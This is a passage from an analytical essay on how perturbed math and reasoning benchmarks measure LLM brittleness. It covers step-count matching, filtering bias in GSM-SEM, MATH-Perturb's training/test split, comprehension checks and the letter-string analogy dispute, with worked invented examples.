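Only GPT-4o-mini scored as well as predicted. The prediction is not very informative for o1-preview, because its scores stayed flat at every level. For most of the other models, scores dropped clearly more with the second clause than with the first.

A mixture of easy and hard questions cannot explain this. Suppose adding a clause has no effect on half the questions and cuts the success rate on the other half by 20% each time. Starting from 100%, the average falls to 90% after one clause and 82% after two, while the constant-rate prediction is 81%. As long as each added clause reduces a given question's success rate by the same proportion, a mixture's score after two clauses will be at or above the prediction.

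However, Mirzadeh and colleagues note that adding a clause does not necessarily add exactly one reasoning step. With two prices, the phone question takes four steps: 10 × 0.6 = 6, 60 − 10 = 50, 50 × 0.5 = 25 and 6 + 25 = 31. With three prices it takes seven, and the discount adds three more, because the solver has to compare the bill with $10, work out 25% of it and subtract.

Each added clause in the phone question adds three steps, so unequal clauses do not explain the extra loss here. If a typical question on the main set takes four steps, Gemma2-27b-it's score of 88.3% implies a success rate of about 96.9% per step. At that rate, its 80.7% with one added clause corresponds to about seven steps, which matches the phone question. Its 63.4% with two added clauses corresponds to almost 15 steps, but the phone question has ten. The second clause may add more steps in other templates, and without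 a step count for each template, it is unclear whether that explains the extra loss.

Calculation slips explain only part of the loss. Gemma2-9b-it's equations were 98.3% correct on the main set, 97.4% with one added clause and 97.1% with two. If its questions contained four, seven and nine equations, like the phone question, its chance of getting them all right would be 93%, 83% and 77%. Its published scores were 79.1%, 68.1% and 41.8%, so slips could account for most of the drop after the first added clause and about a quarter of the drop after the second. The 79.1% and 41.8% scores are less certain than the 68.1%, because the published table gives the same two figures for the base model.

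Mirzadeh and colleagues take the accelerating loss of accuracy as further support for their view that the models match patterns. They also found that fine-tuning Phi-3.5 on questions with one added clause slightly raised accuracy on such questions and lowered it on questions with two. The fine-tuning result fits their view, but the acceleration shows only that the steps are not independent trials with a fixed success rate. A solver, whether a model or a person, may get worse at each step when there are more intermediate results to track. The added clauses make the questions harder by design, so the loss of accuracy on these sets is not in itself evidence of brittleness.

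### Comparing questions with equal step counts

To compare questions of equal length and number of solution steps, a researcher needs a step count for each question. GSM8K's reference solutions mark their calculations, so a program can count the steps for the original questions. A question about a bakery order, for example, has four steps: 3 × 68 = 204, 2 × 80 = 160, 6 × 55 = 330, and the final sum of 694. For each perturbed item, the researcher writes a reference solution in the same style and counts its steps. The researcher then groups both sets by step count and text length and compares accuracy within each group. To get one overall figure, the researcher averages the differences using the same group weights for both sets.

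In an invented example, a model solves 95% of questions with up to three steps and 80% of those with more, and perturbing the questions does not change either rate. Questions with up to three steps make up 60% of the originals but only 30% of the perturbed items.

Originals: 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89.0

Perturbed items: 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 80 = 84.5

The 4.5-point drop comes entirely from the mix of questions and disappears when short questions are compared with short ones and long with long.

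The number of steps depends on how the reference solution is written. A 25% discount takes one step if the solver multiplies by 0.75 and two if the solver finds the discount and subtracts it. Two four-step questions can also differ greatly in difficulty, because one may need only small additions while the other includes two long multiplications. If every alteration adds two steps, the perturbed items with the most steps have no originals to match. Padding the originals with irrelevant sentences to equalise length adds an auxiliary demand, since the solver then has to recognise what to ignore.

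A regression avoids the empty groups by estimating the effects of steps and length from all the questions at once. The mixed-effects model that Długosz and colleagues used to adjust for number size can be extended like this:

Correct ~ Variant + steps + words + γ + (1 | Id)

Here "steps" is the number of solution steps and "words" is the length of the question. Długosz and colleagues did not need the two extra terms, because the questions in GSM-Symbolic's main set keep the solution steps of their templates.

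If every step has the same success rate, each extra step lowers the log-odds of success by less than the one before. At 97% per step, the log-odds fall by 0.72 between two and four steps, by 0.44 between four and six, and by 0.32 between six and eight. The simplest version of this regression assumes equal drops, so it would misjudge the effect of a step at both ends. Giving each step count its own coefficient solves this, provided there are enough questions for each.

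A harder problem arises when every perturbed item has the same number of extra steps, say two. The regression can then separate the effect of the extra steps from that of the alteration only by comparing short templates with long ones. Long templates may be hard for other reasons, and the regression's baseline for each template absorbs much of the difference between them. Varying the number of steps within a template, as the added-clause sets do, and including ordinary added steps as well as the alteration under study solves this.

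### Variants that keep every calculation

Matching is simpler when the alteration doesn't change the solution. In one experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the proper names in their templates, such as those of people, places, foods and currencies, and kept the numbers and steps. The models' scores on the original questions were near the centre of their scores on the 50 renamed versions. When the numbers changed, the scores were lower and more spread out.

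When the calculation stayed the same, these 2024 models showed little or no drop. This does not rule out contamination, because a renamed question has the same answer as the original, and a model that has memorized the answer can still give it.

The scores still varied between renamed versions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues find striking because they would not expect it of a pupil who understood the maths. They think an ideal reasoner should solve either every renamed copy of a question or none, and they show that Gemma2-9b solves some copies and fails others. Ivanova and colleagues instead treated each answer as a weighted coin toss, which would make the scores of a model with 87% accuracy vary with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points on 100 questions. Whichever view is right, variation around an unchanged average is instability, which the perturbation drop does not measure.

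A template can also change a question's structure by accident. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, found GSM-Symbolic questions in which the number of fish a man catches had changed but the list of their weights had not. In one, he catches six cods, but the question gives the weights of only the first, second and last, so it cannot be solved as written.

Their own method changes a question's story but keeps its calculation. A language model either writes a new question to fit an existing solution, or rewrites the original question with new facts and the same numbers. For example, a plague that infects people becomes a spreading rumour. A program checks that the numbers match, another language model judges whether the old answer is still right, and a similarity filter removes variants too close to the original or to one another. The tests covered 14 model configurations, nearly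 all from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. Newer models have since replaced them.

Singh and colleagues tried to keep the difficulty roughly the same but did not check whether they had. Their reviewers judged whether each variant made sense and kept the key numbers and the answer, but not whether it was as hard as the original. Only variants that passed this review entered the results. Some variants are plainly harder. In one pair, a shopper with $1,100 spends all but $11 in the first version and is left with 1% of her money in the second. The answer is the same, but the second version needs an extra calculation. Singh and colleagues list such added indirection among the main causes of failure.

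The last stage of the method deliberately makes the variants harder. Three other models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, attempt every variant. The strictest setting discards any variant that all three solve. Milder settings keep such a variant if its similarity to the original falls within a certain range. Singh and colleagues applied the method to GSM8K, to GSM-Symbolic and to GSM-Plus, an earlier collection of GSM8K variants with new numbers, new operations, rewording and distracting sentences. The table gives the average drop from the original GSM8K questions.

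| Source of the variants | No filter (points) | Middle setting (points) | Strictest setting (points) | Variants kept at the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.3 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 111 of 685 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 4.0 | 8.3 | 26.2 | 391 of 2,525 |
| GSM-Plus | 5.0 | 13.5 | 27.7 | 279 of 1,436 |

The headline drop of about 28%, at the bottom right, combines GSM-Plus's own changes, the new stories and a filter that removed four fifths of the variants. Without the filter, the drop on rewritten GSM-Plus questions was 5.0 points, and the drop on GSM-Plus questions without new stories was already 5.4 points.

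An invented example shows how much such a filter can lower scores by itself. Of 1,000 variants that are exactly as hard as the originals, 900 are easy, with a 99% chance that any model solves each one, and 100 are hard, with a 60% chance. The average score is 95.1% on both sets. If the filter keeps only the variants that at least one of three models fails, about 27 easy ones and 78 hard ones remain. A fourth model scores 69.9% on them, which is a drop of 25 points, and none of it is due to the alteration. A fair test would apply the same filter to the originals.

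The unfiltered results are therefore the most informative. Giving GSM8K questions new stories with the same calculation lowered scores by an average of 2.3 points, a statistically significant drop for 11 of the 14 configurations. Simple paraphrases lowered scores by 1.2 points, which was not significant for any configuration. So scores still drop slightly when the numbers and answers stay the same, although added indirection may account for some of the drop.

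Familiarity with the originals may account for more. While checking the variants, Singh and colleagues found one that wrongly described a peach drink as 60% water, where the original had four sixths. Llama-4-Maverick's answer used two thirds, which did not appear in the variant, and reached the original answer of 14 litres instead of the 13.4 that is correct for the altered question. When they applied the method to other benchmarks, two models lost about five points on one from 2022 and gained about three on one from November 2025. That pattern would also fit contamination, but the example they print from the 2022 benchmark is faulty. It asks for the period covered by a restaurant's happy hour and dinner service, which run from 2pm to 10pm, but the answer key says 2pm to 8pm.

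### Changing the method on purpose

*MATH-Perturb* compares changes to a problem that keep its solution method with changes that break it. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds modified 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a dataset of American high-school competition problems. For each problem they wrote a simple modification that the same method still solves, usually by changing numbers, and a hard modification that needs a different and more difficult method. They kept the text of both as close as possible to the original and made sure the answers changed. A second annotator checked every answer.

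One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table sit in consecutive seats. Of the 120 ways to choose three people, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard modification, the three people present in a specific order, and the problem is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now sit in the middle, which leaves 20 of 720 ordered choices, or 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new condition to the original one and answered 1/12.

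The researchers tested 18 models, all now old, the newest from December 2024. The table shows nine of them and the average for all 18. The last two columns split the change on the simple modifications by whether the original problem came from MATH's training set (164 problems) or test set (115).

| Model | Original (%) | Simple (%) | Hard (%) | Change on simple, training set (points) | Change on simple, test set (points) |
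|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | −4.9 | +3.5 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | −0.6 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | −7.9 | −0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | −5.5 | −7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | −9.1 | −4.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | −9.8 | +1.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 26.2 | 28.7 | 14.3 | −0.6 | +7.0 |
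| MetaMath-13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 | −25.0 | +2.6 |
| Average of all 18 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 34.1 | −4.2 | −0.1 |

The split between training and test problems works as a difficulty control. If the simple modifications had made the problems harder, they should have lowered scores on both groups. The models lost an average of 4.2 points on problems from the training set, which developers may legitimately use, and almost nothing on problems from the test set. MetaMath-13B contributes much of this difference, but without it the average losses are still 3.0 points on training problems and 0.3 on test problems. The small drop on simple modifications therefore seems to occur mostly because the modified problems are less familiar. Results for individual models are harder to interpret, because one test problem is worth 0.9 points and three models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lost more than five points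 on the test problems.

On the hard modifications, by contrast, the average drop was 21.0 points on training problems and 18.2 on test problems, so familiarity with particular solutions can explain little of it. The drop could occur because the new problems are harder, or because models apply the old method where it no longer works. A set of equally hard problems that do not resemble well-known ones could distinguish these explanations, but MATH-Perturb does not include one.

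Its researchers instead read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. With 20 answers per model, the true figure for o1-mini could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%. Some of these errors look like brittleness. For example, when a problem asked for the smallest integer that satisfied an equation, o1-mini sometimes listed all the solutions, as the original problem had required.

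They also showed the models the original problem and its solution before asking the modified one. This helped nearly every model on the simple modifications. On the hard ones, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had previously failed and failed 24 it had previously solved. The researchers attribute such new failures to the misleading example, but they do not report how many answers would have changed on a second attempt without it. Some would have, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in half of 20 attempts at the round-table problem.

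The annotators' sense of difficulty did not always match the models' results. In up to 9% of cases, a model solved the hard modification but failed both the original and the simple one. This happened once in 279 problems for o1-mini and 25 times for Claude 3 Opus. After inspecting these cases, the researchers attributed them to a mismatch between what the models can do and what the annotators find difficult. Chance may also explain some of them, since a model that solves a problem half the time will sometimes fail the easy version and solve the hard one. Either way, a skilled annotator's label is not enough to match individual items for a model.

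### Equal procedures, unequal familiarity

A design that predates most of these benchmarks keeps the procedure the same and varies how common the task is. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of such tasks. In one pair, the models had to either multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, the familiar conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, or multiply it by 7/5 and add 31. The researchers also compared ciphers that shift every letter of a text by a fixed number of places, where a shift of 13 is by far the most common online. The models did better on the more common task in each pair, although both tasks need the same steps.

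The team repeated the tests in 2024 on an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than its predecessors, especially on the rare tasks, but it was still more accurate on common tasks and likely answers, and it used less text to reason about them. Frequency therefore still affected that model, which is now old, but less than it affected its predecessors.

Pairs like these come closer to testing brittleness than most perturbations do, because the procedure is written out in full in both items. They are still not perfectly matched, since multiplying by 7 and multiplying by 9 can involve different carries, and a solver who knows the Fahrenheit formula by heart has an advantage unrelated to following instructions. Using many different multipliers and shifts for the rare tasks would reduce the problem with carries.

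### Do step counts and length measure difficulty?

This matching assumes that steps and length are related to how often models fail. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, tested a related assumption on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of 1,000 open-weight models, mostly from older families such as Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2, and then tried to predict that difficulty from the text.

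The number of words in an MMLU question explained 0.6% of the variation in difficulty. Nine measures of structure, including sentence complexity, rare words and the depth of reasoning the text seems to require, together explained 3.3%. A language model given the question and its answer options explained 12.7%, and the subject alone explained 13.5%. Matching MMLU questions by length would therefore leave nearly all the differences in difficulty in place. This is partly because MMLU depends heavily on knowledge. In science and maths subjects, the nine measures explained 7.3%, but word count still explained only 1.2%.

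The evidence is weaker for maths word problems. Paquin and Jain's reasoning-depth score builds a graph from words that signal operations or conditions and finds the longest weighted path through it. After they controlled for length, the score had a partial correlation of 0.155 with the number of calculations in GSM8K reference solutions, which accounts for about 2% of the remaining variation, and it did not track the human-assigned difficulty levels on MATH. A companion measure, the number of operations in the graph, was almost identical to length, with a correlation of 0.985. A score computed from the question text is thus a poor substitute for counting the steps in a solution.

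None of this tests whether step counts predict models' failures, because Paquin and Jain compared GSM8K's counts with their own score but not with those failures. The best evidence here that more steps make problems harder for models is still the added-clause sets, where most models lost accuracy with each extra clause.

The effect of depth also differs between models. Using a response model that allows for guessing, Paquin and Jain estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in depth lowers the log-odds of success on science and maths questions by 0.30 for a model of average ability, and by a further 0.09 for each unit of ability above that. A simpler analysis had suggested a much stronger link between ability and sensitivity to depth, but it produced a similar link on simulated data that contained none. On a four-option test, a weak model already scores about 25% by guessing, so its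 score has little room to fall and it looks less sensitive to depth than it is.

Before matching on solution steps, a researcher can check whether step count affects the model's accuracy by plotting one against the other on unaltered questions. For a model like o1-preview, whose score did not fall even with two added clauses, the plot would probably be flat, and matching on steps would not reduce its perturbation drop.

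## Removing the extra demand with tools and comprehension checks

Matching makes a demand equal in both sets of questions, but it cannot do this when a perturbation adds a demand that the originals lack, such as counting along an unfamiliar alphabet. The researcher can instead remove the demand, for example by giving the model a tool that does the counting, and see whether the perturbation drop disappears. If no tool can remove the demand, the researcher can test separately whether the model can meet it, using a simple question that requires little else.

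### What a vanished drop shows

The tool test needs four scores, because a tool may also help on the original items. The table shows two invented models.

| | Originals (%) | Perturbed items (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A without the tool | 85 | 60 | 25 |
| Model A with the tool | 87 | 84 | 3 |
| Model B without the tool | 70 | 45 | 25 |
| Model B with the tool | 95 | 70 | 25 |

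The tool removes 22 points of Model A's 25-point drop, so most of the drop depended on the demand the tool took over. Model B gains 25 points on both sets, so its drop does not change. A researcher who tried the tool only on the perturbed items would see Model B reach 70%, its old score on the originals, and could wrongly conclude that the drop had vanished.

If the drop disappears when the model has a tool, that is good evidence that the model can do the rest of the task, so its failures without the tool do not prove that it lacks the skill being tested. It is weaker evidence about why the model failed, because the tool may do part of the skill itself or turn an unfamiliar question back into a familiar one. Researchers also tend to change the prompt when they add a tool, as Długosz and colleagues did with their code prompts for GSM-Symbolic, and the new prompt may help by itself. A drop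 that remains is ambiguous too, because the model may not have used the tool where it needed it.

### Checking that the model understood the change

Some perturbations change the rules of a task, so the model must understand the new rules before it can apply them. Tools can't easily take over that demand. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, test it separately with a "counterfactual comprehension check". They gave models 11 tasks under their usual rules and under changed ones, such as chess with the knights and bishops swapped. For each task, they added a much simpler question that uses the same description of the changed rules and has a different answer under the usual ones.

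One of the tasks is adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 + 5 makes twelve, which is one nine and three left over. In base 10 it would be 62. For the comprehension check, the model must give the next integer after a given number. After 28 comes 30 in base 9, and a model that has ignored the base-9 instruction will answer 29.

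The table shows the results for the four models, all now old, when prompted to think step by step. The last column multiplies each model's base-10 score by its score on the comprehension check, which roughly estimates what it would score in base 9 if misunderstanding were its only problem.

| Model | Base 10 (%) | Base 9 (%) | Check in base 9 (%) | Base 9 if misunderstanding were the only problem (%) |
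|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.0 | 9.8 | 77.0 | 76 |
| Claude v1.3 | 98.7 | 0.9 | 47.5 | 47 |
| PaLM-2 | 82.2 | 0.6 | 53.5 | 44 |

By this calculation, misunderstanding explains about 10 of the 60 points that GPT-4 lost but more than half of Claude's loss, so the check is most useful for GPT-4. Wu and colleagues accept that misunderstanding confounds the comparison for models that often fail the check, but they think many of the gaps are too large for misunderstanding to explain fully.

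The check does not make the two versions equally hard. Wu and colleagues point out that base-9 sums have more digits on average and that base 11 needs an extra digit symbol, and they doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists. Base 8 and base 9 should be about equally hard to work out, but GPT-4 scored 60.2% in base 8 and 38.6% in base 9. Base 8 is common in computing, so familiarity probably explains much of that difference. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 reached 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 10, so most of the original gap between those bases came from something that examples can supply.

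Wu and colleagues also warn that the check is itself a task, which a model can fail for reasons other than misunderstanding the rules. Another of their tasks uses an invented version of the programming language Python that numbers the items in a list from one instead of zero. In the check, the model has to work out what very short programs print, which is the same skill the main task tests. One such program picks item 4 from the string "qrstu", which is "u" in Python and "t" in the invented language. GPT-3.5 scored 94.1% on this check under the usual rules and 25.9% under the changed ones. It may have misunderstood the change, or it may have understood it and failed to apply it. If a researcher attributes all such failures to misunderstanding, the estimate of brittleness will be too low. The estimate can also be too high, because a model can answer one easy question about a new rule and still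 lose track of the rule during a longer calculation.

### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

Researchers have used both the tool test and comprehension checks in a dispute about whether GPT models can reason by analogy. The dispute began in 2023, when the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu compared GPT-3 with 57 undergraduates on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, the solver sees how one string of letters changes and must change another string in the same way. If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". GPT-3 did better than the average student on most types of letter-string problem, and the psychologists concluded that it had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems without training on them.

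Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar problems in its training data. They made less familiar ones by shuffling the alphabet and by making the letters move two places instead of one. This problem, which uses their alphabet, combines both changes:

> Alphabet: xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse
>
> q a h v → q a h m
>
> k w b f → ?

The first three letters stay the same. The fourth changes from v to m, which is two places later in this alphabet (v, g, m). Two places after f is t (f, z, t), so the answer is "k w b t".

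Hodel and West tested 121 undergraduates, who each solved 18 problems: six originals, six with the larger step and six with both the larger step and the shuffled alphabet. The students were about equally accurate on all three sets, although Webb had expected the new problems to be much harder for people. When both changes applied, GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right on four of the six problem types. It did well only on the other two, deleting a repeated letter and putting given letters in order, which never require finding a letter that is not already in the string.

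Their own comprehension check was weak. They gave GPT-3 the shuffled alphabet with the ordinary one-place step and judged that it could handle the change because it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on all but one problem type. A model that keeps only 30% has already lost most of its accuracy before the step gets larger.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) extended their earlier critique with a more systematic test. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the problems to 263 people recruited online and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some problems added one or more complications, such as reversing the second string or doubling each of its letters. The table gives accuracy across all the alphabets, including the ordinary one.

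| Solver | No complication (%) | One (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

On problems without a complication, people did about as well with strange alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the models' scores fell sharply. The harder problems are weaker evidence about brittleness because everyone did badly on them even with the ordinary alphabet. With one complication and an alphabet of symbols, people's accuracy dropped substantially too.

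Lewis and Mitchell used a stricter comprehension check than Hodel and West. They asked the models which letter comes next or before in a given alphabet, including for letters that had moved. For those letters, GPT-4 gave the correct next letter every time and the correct previous letter 97% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 95% on the next letter and 75% on the previous one. GPT-3, which they could test only on the next letter, scored 82%. GPT-4 could therefore work out which letter followed which, so its failures on one-place problems need another explanation.

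### GPT-4 with a code interpreter

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) answered Hodel and West, and the earlier critique by Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. Webb and colleagues argued that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to convert letters into positions, which requires precise counting, a known weakness of language models. In the problem above, "q a h v" becomes 13, 14, 15, 16 and "q a h m" becomes 13, 14, 15, 18. The target "k w b f" becomes 4, 5, 6, 7, so the answer is 4, 5, 6, 9, and the ninth letter is t. On their view, counting is an auxiliary demand, and the poor scores don't measure analogical reasoning.

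To test this, they used Hodel and West's alphabet with steps of one and two places. Ninety-nine people each solved six problems with a one-place step, and 97 others each solved six with a two-place step. A January 2024 version of GPT-4, now old, answered 300 problems of each kind without a tool. The same version then attempted 60 of each kind with a code interpreter, which it typically used to look up the letters' positions, although the prompt did not tell it to.

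Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people (P = 8.9 × 10⁻¹³). With code, its accuracy did not differ significantly from theirs (P = 0.496). People and GPT-4 without code both did worse when the step was two places rather than one. Hodel and West's result for people was different, but they compared the two-place problems with ordinary ones and did not give people one-place problems in the shuffled alphabet.

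With 60 problems per step size, the test could easily miss a real gap. GPT-4 with code made 50 errors in 120 problems, so it solved 67% of the one-place problems and 50% of the two-place ones. The margin of error on each figure is about 12 points either way. The average also combines types of problem on which it did very well and very badly:

| Problem type | One-place step, correct out of 10 | Two-place step, correct out of 10 |
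|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Replace the last letter with a later one | 10 | 9 |
| Replace the first letter with an earlier one | 8 | 8 |
| Delete a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Correct the letter that is out of place | 0 | 0 |
| Sort the letters | 3 | 3 |

The top row contains some of the best evidence for the counting explanation. GPT-4 failed nine two-place problems of this type, and on all nine it wrongly assumed that the step was one place instead of using code to measure it. It used code on the one it solved.

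Some of the answers scored as wrong in the bottom rows are arguably valid. Webb and colleagues give the example of "x k l y w" changing to "x y l k w", which puts the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet. A solver could also describe it as swapping the second and fourth letters. For the target "h r q a j", sorting gives "j r q a h" and swapping gives "h a q r j". The scoring accepts only the first, but 23 of GPT-4's 50 errors (46%) followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39% they cite for people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Accuracy therefore understates how well both people and GPT-4 do on these problems, and partly measures whether the solver prefers the rule that the designers had in mind.

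They also checked for contamination, because this version of GPT-4 had training data up to December 2023, after Hodel and West had put their problems online. GPT-4 with code did about as well on a newly shuffled alphabet. Without code, an older version trained on data up to April 2023 did about as well as the newer one. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the two conditions differ in more than the tool. Without code, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to give only the answer and set it to choose the most likely next token. With code, it could reason at length, its output was partly random, and they asked again whenever it declined to answer. Step-by-step reasoning alone can help with a problem like this, so the experiment needed a condition in which GPT-4 reasoned at length without code. It also lacked any test with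 the ordinary alphabet. Without one, the results show how GPT-4 with code compares with people on the shuffled alphabet, but not how much of the drop the tool removed.

### Do the problems require counting?

Lewis and Mitchell replied in their follow-up that a solver does not have to know that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. The solver only needs to understand what a next or previous letter is, and can find that letter in the alphabet in the prompt. They add that letter-string problems were designed to exclude arithmetic. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that people do not write code to solve these problems but consider this irrelevant. They argue that cognitive abilities can be separate, so a system might be good at analogies and bad at counting, just as a young child might fail a reasoning test because of some other demand in it.

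Lewis and Mitchell are right about one-place problems, and their comprehension check shows that GPT-4 could find the next letter. Two-place problems are less clear because the solver must notice that one letter lies between v and m, then skip one letter after f. This is a kind of counting, though much simpler than numbering the whole alphabet.

In their follow-up, the code may have removed the unfamiliarity along with the counting. It converts the unfamiliar string "b f z t" to 6, 7, 8, 9, and continuing a run of consecutive numbers is a very familiar task. Wu and colleagues describe the same risk in their own tasks, where a model may find a simple way to translate changed conditions back into the usual ones. Removing the unfamiliarity explains the follow-up results at least as well as removing the counting does, since GPT-4 with code did well on most of the problem types that become simple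 number patterns and badly on correcting and sorting, where the translation helps less. Still, GPT-4 found the translation by itself, which is a useful ability.

A better tool would handle only the disputed demand, for example by returning the letter after a given one without revealing any positions. If GPT-4 matched human performance with that tool, and could already name the next letter without it, the difficulty would be in combining steps instead of counting. Neither group ran this test.

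Counting also cannot explain the rest of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They tested people and models on grids of digits in which the solver works out the missing entry from the patterns in the rows and columns. In the 2023 study the gap was always at the bottom right. When they moved it to a random position, people's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 77.1%, while GPT-4's fell from 81.0% to 47.7%. GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions of a simple grid. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected people or GPT-4. They also had people and GPT-4 choose which of two stories was a better analogy to a third. GPT-4 chose correctly in all 18 problems when the right answer came first and in 13 of 18 when it came second, while people scored 78% in both orders.

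A model that reads text from left to right may have more trouble with a gap in the first row than with one at the end, so moving the gap may add a demand for models. Changing the order of the two stories adds no obvious demand for people or models, so sensitivity to order is a clearer sign of brittleness, although this result rests on only 18 stories. All these results come from old versions of GPT-4, and the prompts for the letter strings and grids left no room for step-by-step reasoning.

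The reply weakens Hodel and West's inference from low scores to a lack of analogical ability, because GPT-4 solved many of the new problems when it could write code and reason at length. But it does not re-establish the broad 2023 claim, since people handled the shuffled alphabet unaided and counting does not explain the drops on the grids and stories.

### When larger numbers also damage the reasoning

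A tool can remove calculation errors only if the model sets up the right calculation. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether larger numbers also affect the set-up. Their benchmark, GSM-Ranges, uses 100 questions from the GSM8K test set that contain only one-digit and two-digit numbers and no division. They replaced these numbers with new ones at six levels. Level 1 keeps the number of digits the same, level 2 uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and each further level multiplies that range by ten, up to 10 million at level 6. Each level has 50 variants of every question.

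In one question, Judy teaches 5 dance classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday. Each class has 15 students who pay $15 each, so her weekly income is (5 × 5 + 8) × 15 × 15 = $7,425. At level 6, she teaches 3,124,213 classes every weekday and 7,832,129 on Saturday, with 25 students in each class paying $35 each. The method is the same, but the answer is about $20.5 billion.

Shrestha and colleagues separated calculation errors from logical ones by redoing the arithmetic in Python after the model had answered. For each wrong answer, GPT-4o translated the model's reasoning into a program, correcting any miscopied numbers but leaving the logic unchanged. If the program produced the right answer, they counted the mistake as non-logical. Otherwise they counted it as logical, the same rule that Yang and colleagues applied to GSM-ALT. They gave GPT-4o a list of the numbers in place of the full question,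 because with the question it tended to repair faulty reasoning. In a manual check, this method classified 197 of 200 responses correctly.

The table shows error rates at the lowest and highest levels. All ten models are now old, and the figures for o3-mini come from only 100 problems per level.

| Model | Logical errors, level 1 (%) | Logical errors, level 6 (%) | Other errors, level 1 (%) | Other errors, level 6 (%) |
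|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.3 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 42.0 |
| WizardMath 7B | 8.1 | 19.1 | 4.1 | 42.5 |
| Mathstral 7B | 9.0 | 14.8 | 2.0 | 27.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5 | 19.4 | 1.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| Phi 3 Mini | 7.7 | 12.2 | 0.5 | 28.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

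For the first nine models, the total error rate rose by an average of 38 points, and logical errors account for between 6 and 7 of those points. Perfect arithmetic would therefore have removed about five sixths of the increase. The rest remains after controlling for calculation, and for Gemma 2 2B this remaining drop in accuracy is 14 points.

Grading errors could account for part of the smaller increases. Llama 3.2 3B answered 88% of the level 6 questions wrongly, so a 1.5% grading error would affect about 1.3 points, while its logical errors rose by 4.9 points. The increases for Gemma, WizardMath and Mistral are much too large for grading errors to explain. Implausible quantities, such as three million classes taught in a day, may also have contributed, as with the $5,274 washer in GSM-ALT. However, logical errors rose mostly at the lower levels. WizardMath's rate went from 8.1% at level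 1 to 14.0% at level 2, where the numbers have three digits and are often less implausible.

These results may differ from those of the code prompts on GSM-Symbolic, which removed the effect of number size for all eight models, because the two experiments moved the arithmetic into a program at different points. With a code prompt, the model plans the solution as a program from the start, so the numbers may interfere less with its reasoning. In GSM-Ranges, the model has already reasoned in prose, and the program only repeats that reasoning. GSM-Ranges also uses much larger numbers. To test whether a tool would remove a drop, a researcher should therefore give the model the tool while it solves the problem, because correcting its arithmetic afterwards may leave errors that it would not have made with the tool.

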